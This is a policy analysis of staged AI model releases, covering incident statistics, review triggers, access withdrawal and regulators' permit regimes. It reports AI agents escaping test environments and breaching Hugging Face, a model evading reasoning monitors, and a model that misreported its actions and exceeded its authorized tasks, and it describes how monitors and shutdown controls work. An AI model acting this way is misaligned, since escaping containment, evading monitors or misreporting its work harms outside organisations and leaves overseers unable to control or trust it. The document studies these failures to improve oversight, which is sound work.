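| 18 August | After a two-week pause in some training, OpenAI keeps its largest planned training run on hold | OpenAI wants more evidence that its models behave as intended | The run starts again on 28 August |
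| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and reserves its advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI judges that they do |
| 3 September | Some cybersecurity customers receive Astra, with other paying customers to follow | Users need a suitable paid plan, and most cannot use the advanced cyber functions | OpenAI begins the wider release |
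| 26 October | OpenAI publishes the safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical | Terra keeps the protections built for Astra | All Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users can have it, as can outside developers |

OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cyber functions from the testers to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for cybersecurity users. *Path to Astra* gives the order of these steps but no minimum length for the testers' stage, and no result that would allow the next stage to begin. The restriction also blocked some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged agencies and businesses would not be able to use Astra for some of their work on repairing flaws.

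OpenAI released Terra to a broad public at once. It had some basis for treating Terra as an update, because it had 53 days of experience with Astra, which had the same rating and similar safeguards. OpenAI considers Astra better for the most complex programming, but *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra matches it on a test of professional computer tasks at a tenth of the price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with Terra, so experience with Astra may not show how often people would try to misuse Terra. The lower price matters less for rich criminal groups, since price was probably never their main obstacle. OpenAI did not release everything it built in this period so widely. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and offered GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

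No published scenario model appears to have supported these steps either. *Path to Astra* gives test results for two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through its own unauthorized actions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers instruct it to.

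These results could be inputs to a scenario model, but they do not estimate how many people would attack, how often, or how much damage they would do. OpenAI compared Astra's abilities with a threshold and then judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. It did not publish a comparison between the release it chose and a slower one. Its choice may have been the right decision, but the published evidence does not show why the stages should have lasted days rather than months.

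### Calculating how long a stage must last

A developer can work out how much incident-free use it needs before it can rule out a given rate of misuse. Suppose that each account has the same chance *p* of causing an incident in any month. If the developer observes *n* account-months (100 accounts for three months make 300), the chance of seeing no incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

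(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After *n* account-months without an incident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate is therefore about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 account-months, the developer needs 3,000 account-months without an incident.

The developer also has to wait for incidents to be discovered. A company may not notice for weeks that someone has broken into its network, and may need longer to connect the attack with an AI model. The table assumes a delay of two months. The last column shows how many incidents would occur on average before the developer noticed the first, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

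| Accounts | Incident-free use needed | Length of stage with the delay | Incidents before the developer notices the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 months | 32 months | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 months | 5 months | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9 days | 2 months and 9 days | 21 |

Admitting more people shortens the stage, but it can't make the stage shorter than the detection delay. It also does more harm if the model is dangerous, because thousands of accounts remain active while the first incident is undiscovered. Faster detection allows a shorter stage and reduces this harm. With a delay of three days instead of two months, the largest group would cause about two incidents before the developer noticed.

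A developer that plans for only the minimum number of account-months will probably need more. Even if the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted level, the chance of no incidents in 3,000 account-months is only 22 per cent. One incident doesn't prove that the rate is too high, but the developer then needs about 4,700 account-months in total to show that it is low enough. It should decide beforehand whether an incident extends the stage or ends it, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain the incident away.

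A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be far too high. Suppose the invented model has 100,000 accounts after full release, or 1.2 million account-months a year. The developer's limit of $100 million in added harm allows five additional successful attacks a year, or one per 240,000 account-months. Showing that the rate is lower than this would take 720,000 account-months, or six years with 10,000 accounts.

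Ruling out Scenario C, in which the safeguards widely fail, is easier. That scenario has 65 more successful attacks a year than the baseline, or about one per 18,500 account-months, so the developer would need to observe 10,000 accounts for five and a half months without one. The developer could shorten this by counting attempts. Scenario C has 500 attempts a year, and if each involves the model and leaves a trace in the developer's records, about three weeks without an attempt would be enough. The developer has to rely on the scenario model and its tests to argue that smaller increases in harm stay below the limit.

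### Why a small, vetted group says little about the public

The formula assumes that first-stage users resemble later users, but vetting is meant to make them different. Suppose that one public applicant in 1,000 would misuse the hypothetical model, and that vetting turns away 99 per cent of such people. The chance that a group of 1,000 vetted users includes even one of them is then about 1 per cent. The stage will therefore almost certainly end without deliberate misuse, whether or not the safeguards work.

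Small groups have the same problem even without vetting. An honest user remains honest for many months, so observing one person for 30 months reveals less than observing 30 people for a month each. If one applicant in 1,000 is a criminal, a random group of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of including none, however long the developer watches them. The 32-month stage in the table would mostly show that those 100 people were harmless.

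A vetted group can still tell the developer much about harm that doesn't require a malicious user, such as a model deleting files or exceeding its permissions while working for an honest customer. At Astra's launch, Pachocki acknowledged uncertainty about how a new model would behave once released, and acknowledged that a model can pursue a goal in ways its user did not intend. Professional users give the model long, realistic tasks in which such behaviour may appear. They can also tell the developer when safeguards block legitimate work.

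To learn about misuse, the developer can pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards during the first stage and fill a later stage by lottery from everyone who applies. The lottery would provide a more representative sample of the public, but patient criminals might behave well until the developer relaxes its monitoring. That is a reason to keep some restrictions on the dangerous functions even after several stages without incident.

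### Minimum lengths, review dates and expiry

A time limit can force people either to wait or to decide. The rules below differ most in what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive on the last day.

| Rule | If the evidence is inconclusive | Who has to make a case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum stage length | The developer may move on once the time has passed | Anyone who wants to move on sooner, if the rule allows it at all |
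| Fixed review date | The result depends on the default chosen beforehand | Whoever wants to depart from that default |
| Permission that expires | Access ends or returns to the previous stage | Whoever wants access to continue |
| Restriction that expires | Access widens | Whoever wants the restriction to continue |

A minimum length for each stage protects the developer's staff from pressure to finish early and gives slow-moving incidents time to appear. But it doesn't ensure that the developer gathers evidence, since a developer can let three months pass without testing anything and still satisfy the rule.

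A fixed review date means somebody has to look at the results. But without a default outcome, whatever is already happening tends to continue, since nobody has to act. The rule should therefore specify whether access stops, stays the same or widens if the reviewers cannot agree.

Permissions that expire are already familiar in computer security. Hurel and colleagues list time-bound access as a control for outside evaluators, and access that persists after it should have ended as a risk. The same rule could apply to customers. If the 100 security teams' access to the invented model ends after six months unless the developer renews it, the developer has to produce evidence to continue. But customers cannot easily build a service on a permission that may lapse, and a developer with hundreds of renewals to consider may start approving them automatically.

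Restrictions that expire put pressure on those who favor caution. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 gave the government up to 30 days to review certain models before a developer shared them with other trusted partners, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Such a limit prevents officials from blocking a release by failing to reach a decision. But a developer that holds most of the data could supply it slowly and wait for the restriction to end.

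The opposite approach sets no end date. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop certain research and notify its competitors, who would also pause related work. They would resume only after reaching safety thresholds. This puts the whole burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable when they control the model and the records, but not when they have no practical way to obtain the proof. For example, if the hypothetical developer had to show that it meets its harm limit from incident counts alone, even a safe model would stay restricted for six years.

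OpenAI uses a stricter default on a much shorter timescale. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is easier to accept for a research task than for a product, because a mistaken pause inconveniences a few colleagues instead of thousands of customers.

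For a product, the default should depend on the cost of each mistake. In the invented example, a year of full release has a net benefit of $560 million if the safeguards hold and a net loss of $700 million if they widely fail. A month of needless restriction costs up to $47 million, and a month of mistaken access about $58 million. Because these costs are similar, the choice of default depends mainly on how likely the safeguards are to fail widely. A developer could open ordinary functions on a set date unless someone objects with evidence, but let permission to write attack code expire. A developer that wants to publish the weights has to make its case beforehand, since it can't recall them.

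### The wait before a model helps to build its successor

A stage can also limit what a developer does with its own model. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models, though it exempts safety work. Freedom Bunker's article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The article also collects criticism of the plan.

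The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one and the process speeds up. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He does not think today's models can build their successors without people, but he expects they may soon be able to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The finding is evidence that the process deserves attention, but it does not indicate how long a wait should be.

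Reports on the essay give purposes for the two periods but no calculation of their lengths. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes the 60 to 90 days as time for safety testing and better security. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and may lengthen it. He argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

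How much a wait slows progress depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can go on using the old one. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

of progress. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would cost 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost 30 to 45. METR's finding compares AI help with no AI help, so the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller than a doubling, and Anthropic's present rule probably costs it less than a week per generation.

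The wait would matter more if development became very fast. Each new generation would have to wait for the one before it, so a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day rule would allow six, and a 90-day rule four. Major models now come months apart, so a 14-day wait hardly limits the current pace. It would prevent an extreme acceleration, but 26 generations a year would still leave people very little time to understand each one.

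Fourteen days also looks short for testing. OpenAI took 25 days to decide that Astra was Critical after announcing that it might be. That is a single case, and OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards during that time, but the decision concerned only one kind of risk. To show from 14 days of customer use that a model takes unauthorized actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 account-months, a developer would need about 6,400 accounts, compared with 1,500 for 60 days and 1,000 for 90. Automated tests can produce far more use in a short time, which is the best argument for a shorter wait, provided the model behaves in the tests as it does in real work.

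Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan is too weak or too strong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A 90-day wait does not make a dangerous model safer if nobody discovers the danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan gives a regulator too much power and would help established companies keep out new ones.

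Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not wait, a rule that delayed each generation by 30 to 45 days could use up much of that lead within a few generations. Amodei proposes combining the rule with strict chip export controls, so the case for 90 days depends partly on whether those controls work.

Anthropic could support a number by publishing, from its own records, how many days after the end of each recent model's training its staff or outside evaluators discovered each serious problem. If they found nearly all of them within two weeks, the present rule would be easy to defend. If serious problems usually appeared in the second or third month, the evidence would favour Amodei's proposal to Congress over his company's practice.

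## Monitoring a stage, triggering a review and withdrawing access

A time limit makes the developer look at the evidence on a planned date. Serious problems can appear sooner, so each stage also needs review triggers, which force a new decision before that date.

### Three kinds of review trigger

A review can follow from observed harm, from an indicator that crosses its threshold, or from an assumption of the scenario that proves false.

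Observed harm, such as a confirmed break-in with the invented model's help, is the hardest evidence to ignore, but it arrives only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may find out before the developer does. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

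An indicator can warn of a problem before anyone is harmed. The hypothetical developer might repeat its tests during a stage and find that testers now succeed in 27 per cent of attempts, above the 25 per cent threshold, because they have learned to use the model better. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. In Astra's case, an uncertain result was enough to trigger the pause.

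An assumption in a scenario can become false while the incident count and the test scores stay the same. The projections for the invented model assume that 50 criminal groups carry out attacks. If somebody starts selling the model's attack code to groups that could never write their own, the projections are out of date before any of them attacks.

Developers often miss failures of this kind because they never wrote the assumption down or because nobody has the job of checking it. People also tend to interpret each warning in a way that preserves the assumption. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on their training, which it considered the riskiest work. That left out the internal tests in which the Hugging Face attack began, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*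 (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Each sign may have looked like a separate fault to repair, but together they contradicted the assumption that the test environments would contain the models.

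OpenAI handled an earlier case better. It gave a limited group of employees monitored access to a model it had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not revealed. The mistake was to assume that those tests would also reveal problems in much longer tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

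For each important assumption, a developer can write such triggers by asking what it would expect to see if the assumption were false. The examples below are for the invented model.

| Assumption | Observation that contradicts it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 groups carry out attacks | Investigators link the model to attacks by ten groups that are new to this kind of crime | Recalculate the projections with more groups and review the stage within a week |
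| A successful attack costs the victim about $20 million | The average of the last ten cases exceeds $40 million | Recalculate the capability threshold |
| The developer learns of most attacks within two months | The police report a case that is four months old and that the developer had missed | Extend the stage and search older records |
| Staff can cut off an account within an hour | A drill takes longer | Admit no new users until a drill succeeds |

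An outsider should be able to tell from the wording whether the observation has occurred. It also helps to require one named person to report on each assumption every month, even when nothing has changed. Otherwise silence could mean either that the assumption holds or that nobody checked. The list will always leave out some assumptions, so the rules should also let any employee call for a review after an event that no scenario allowed for.

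### How many incidents should force a review

Suppose the modellers expect an average of 2 incidents a month in a later stage of the invented release if the safeguards hold (Scenario A), and 6 if they widely fail (Scenario C). An incident here is a confirmed attempt to use the model in an attack, whether or not it succeeds. These figures apply to one limited stage, so they differ from those for a full release.

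If incidents occur independently at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of exactly *k* incidents in a month is

*P*(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

If incidents average 2 a month, the chance of four or fewer in a month is 94.7 per cent. A trigger set at 5 or more therefore fires in about 5 per cent of months even though the safeguards are working. The chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.947¹², or about 48 per cent. If incidents average 6 a month, the same trigger has a 71 per cent chance of firing in the first month and a 92 per cent chance of firing within two months.

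| Trigger: incidents in a month | False alarm in a given month (A) | At least one false alarm in a year (A) | Fires in the first month (C) | Fires within two months (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 84% | 85% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 48% | 71% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% |

Suppose that every alarm leads the developer to suspend the stage for a week. Lowering the trigger from 5 to 4 then adds about one week of needless suspension a year in Scenario A, and in Scenario C it raises the alarm about a week earlier on average. A month of mistaken access to the invented model is only slightly worse than a month of needless restriction, so the choice between 4 and 5 is close and depends on how likely the developer considers Scenario C. Raising the trigger to 7 avoids about four days of needless suspension a year in Scenario A but delays the alarm by about five weeks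 in Scenario C, so it is worthwhile only if Scenario C is very unlikely.

After an alarm, the developer still cannot be sure which scenario is true. If it considers only A and C, and gives C a 10 per cent chance beforehand, a month with 5 or more incidents raises that chance to about 60 per cent. This justifies an urgent review and perhaps a short suspension, but not abandoning the release.

Counting over a longer period reduces false alarms. A trigger at 8 or more incidents in two months has a 27 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, compared with 48 per cent for the monthly trigger. In Scenario C, the two triggers are about equally likely to fire within two months. But the two-month trigger usually rules out acting after the first month.

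Real incidents are not independent, because one group may try five times in a week. This makes false alarms more common, but the developer can partly correct for it by counting groups instead of attempts.

### What under-reporting does to a trigger

These calculations assume that the developer finds every incident. If it finds only half, it will find an average of 1 a month in Scenario A and 3 in Scenario C.

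| Trigger: known incidents in a month | False alarm in a given month (A) | Fires in the first month (C) | Fires within two months (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% | 82% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% | 58% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 18% | 34% |
| 7 or more | 0.01% | 3% | 7% |

Every trigger now produces fewer false alarms, but the trigger at 5 misses Scenario C for two months about two times in three, and the trigger at 7 is almost useless. The developer could mistake the drop in false alarms for good news. Lowering the trigger to 3 helps, but because the developer has less evidence, it still produces more false alarms and misses Scenario C more often than a trigger at 5 with full reporting.

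The developer may also find a smaller share of incidents when the safeguards fail, because people who can get around a model's refusals may be able to evade monitoring too. The known incidents in Scenario C could then look much like those in Scenario A.

The 2026 incidents suggest that early counts can be far too low. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and that by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. The second figure counts incidents rather than organizations, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

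A developer can estimate how much its monitoring misses by checking a random sample of the activity that looked harmless. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring checks for suspicious patterns inside the model. The company set it to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity this layer does not flag to a second layer, where another model examines it. Two real incidents in that sample would suggest about 40 in all the unflagged activity. The estimate leaves out any incidents that the second layer also misses.

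Better detection takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much as the model activity it covered. Customers are also harder to monitor if they don't let the developer keep their data. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announced a system that analyses such customers' content automatically, without giving employees access, and keeps only narrowly defined signs of abuse. If the developer of the invented model had many such customers but no system like this, it would need a lower trigger or a separate estimate of misuse among them.

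### Replaying the July attack

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and in October it tested the new system on a recording of its agents' actions in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could then have stopped the agents before they reached any outside service.

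The result suggests that running monitors during tests would have made a large difference. But OpenAI knew about the attack when it improved the system, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay. One recording also doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms in ordinary work. Nor does it show whether staff would have responded in time, and the alert of 27 June had not been enough to prevent the attack.

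A real incident on 20 September provides better evidence. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate it. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began to review the alert three minutes later. However, this is a single case, and there is no detection time for incidents that the monitors miss.

### The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

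In response to the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. OpenAI also tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. It resumed training on 1 October.

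The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's main finding, that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that required more skill, an important gap because OpenAI has rated some of its models Critical for their skill at attacking computer systems.

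Outsiders had little opportunity to check the decision. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the restart, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI does not appear to have published such documentation for the restart.

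In the same period, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

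This review took place before customers had access, so OpenAI had nothing to withdraw. The press reports don't name the two evaluations or give the results needed to pass. By November OpenAI was describing the safeguards of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back GPT-6.1.

### What withdrawing access can and cannot undo

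Withdrawing access mostly prevents further harm and leaves earlier harm in place.

A developer that has prepared to do so can quickly stop a model on its own servers. OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that halts a research task within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the model needs Control Room's permission before it produces an answer, so if Control Room fails, the models it covers stop too.

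Cutting off every user of the hypothetical model would also cut off companies using it to repair their software. The developer could instead temporarily stop the model from writing attack code for anyone, while letting vetted security teams keep using it to search for flaws.

Users may also have trained their own models on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous skills without the safeguards of the original. A model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for distillation. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with its new ones. If the tests reflect what real attackers can do, the new safeguards are a great improvement, but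 they can't recover anything that people have already extracted.

Software flaws that a model finds remain dangerous until they are fixed. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Users still have to install that version. The invented developer should therefore keep a record of the flaws its model finds, where its customer agreements allow, so that it can warn the software's makers as soon as it suspects misuse.

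A developer cannot withdraw access to a model after publishing its weights, but a review trigger can still lead it to warn likely victims, help them repair their systems or hold back its next model.

### What a resumption decision should record

Whether the developer suspends access itself or a regulator orders it to, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023, somebody eventually has to decide whether to restore it. The people who want the model back will usually know the most about the repairs, so a written record is important for anyone who has to check their judgement. It should include:

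- which trigger fired, when it fired and when somebody first acted on it;
- what caused the problem, and whether an assumption of the scenario model proved false;
- what the developer changed, who tested the changes, and what result they had agreed beforehand to require;
- which known weaknesses remain;
- what harm the suspension could not undo, and whom the developer has warned;
- which users and functions return first, and under what triggers and time limits;
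- who made the decision, and who objected.

OpenAI's public account of its October restart covers the general cause, the repairs and the test results. It does not appear to include any objections or a pass mark set before the tests.

Independent evaluators may be able to fill some of these gaps next time. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may be well placed to check repairs before a future restart. The plan provides for access and public reports but does not appear to let the evaluators block a restart.

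For the invented model, the record should also include whether the incident count resets after a suspension. If the developer resets it to zero every time, the model could have four incidents in each of several months without ever reaching the trigger of 5, even though Scenario A would very rarely produce that pattern. The developer should keep a running total that includes earlier months and set a second trigger for that total before restoring access.

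## How regulators have staged permission

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to widen, suspend or restore access. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes these decisions for driverless cars, and it has already had to withdraw a permission.

### Permits for driverless cars in California

In California, a company needs three permits in turn for its autonomous vehicles. The first allows testing with a safety driver behind the wheel, the second allows testing without one, and the third allows commercial service. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that require a minimum number of test miles in each testing phase. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for autonomous heavy trucks, which the state had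 previously kept off its roads. A company therefore needs a million test miles before it can put heavy trucks into commercial service, and according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, 200,000 of them must be in California.

These distances prove little about safety. As with account-months, a record of *n* miles without an incident shows only that the rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 50,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a rate of one crash every 17,000 miles. To show that its cars are no deadlier than average, a company would need about 243 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet the DMV's minimum in five days. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state requires a specific number of test miles, and that California kept the requirement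 despite research of this kind.

The mileage rule is better understood as a minimum stage length that a company can meet only by driving. Driving the required miles will reveal a car that needs human help every thousand miles. For rarer dangers, the DMV has to rely on the company's safety case, which the new rules also require. The department may discuss that case with outside experts.

The rules also create something close to review triggers. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must then inform the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a danger to others. The DMV can then limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather it operates in, without suspending the whole service.

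The rules may not last in this form. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all the permits it needed to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

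On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials video that ended before the dragging, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection had often interfered, and the employees had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

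The case is a fairly encouraging test of how a regulator withdraws permission. The DMV sent Cruise back to the first stage, where it could still test with safety drivers, and left Waymo's permits alone. It set no end date for the suspension but told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement. The case doesn't show whether the DMV would have judged the repairs well, because General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

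The case is less encouraging about detection. Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver, far more than the 2026 rules require, but those miles had not revealed how a car would behave after such a collision. The regulator also depended on Cruise for the evidence against the company. An AI regulator would depend on the developer even more, because bystanders can see a car drag a pedestrian, but the only record of a model's misuse may be on the developer's servers.

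### The US executive order of June 2026

The United States has no comparable permit system for AI models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

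Under the order, agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the order gives officials no power to refuse permission.

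Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, and avoids publishing a guide to useful attack skills. But nobody outside the process can check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to all companies.

The 30 days run only until the first partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after the partner stage, so the full delay can be longer. A voluntary review can affect companies almost as much as a compulsory one. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review.

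### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the order gave agencies 60 days for their first tasks. The government intervened with two companies before that period ended. The Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI offered a limited preview before a wider release in July.

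Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The DMV had told Cruise what it had to do, but neither of these restrictions appears to have had a published condition for ending it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies strengthened their safeguards, officials decided they had overestimated the danger, or the companies simply bargained well.

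Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe this kind of "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The argument for it is that the executive can act within days of learning about a dangerous ability, while Congress may need years. But the need to impose restrictions quickly doesn't explain why the government gave no reasons when it lifted them.

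Anthropic accepted government power in principle. That same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory. Anthropic published a framework under which an agency could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of planning that a scenario model supports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet the requirements of the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations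 is one of them.

A developer first identifies the large-scale risks its model could pose and writes "systemic risk scenarios" for each. These describe how a harm could come about, so they resemble SaferAI's attack types more than the three possible futures of the invented model. The developer then uses them to model the risk and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code accepts either numerical or qualitative estimates.

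Next, the developer defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and depend at least partly on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use other criteria.

The Code also requires the developer to leave a safety margin that accounts for several sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may fail to bring out everything it can do, and attackers may get around its safeguards. The invented developer would leave such a margin by using only half of the permitted increase in risk, though the Code would call for an explanation of why half is enough.

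For each tier, the developer estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. If-then commitments were meant to make such forecasts unnecessary, but here they are useful for planning, because a developer that expects to reach a tier in six months has to start building the safeguards now. The forecasts also create a record, which gives regulators grounds to demand a wider margin if a developer repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it predicted.

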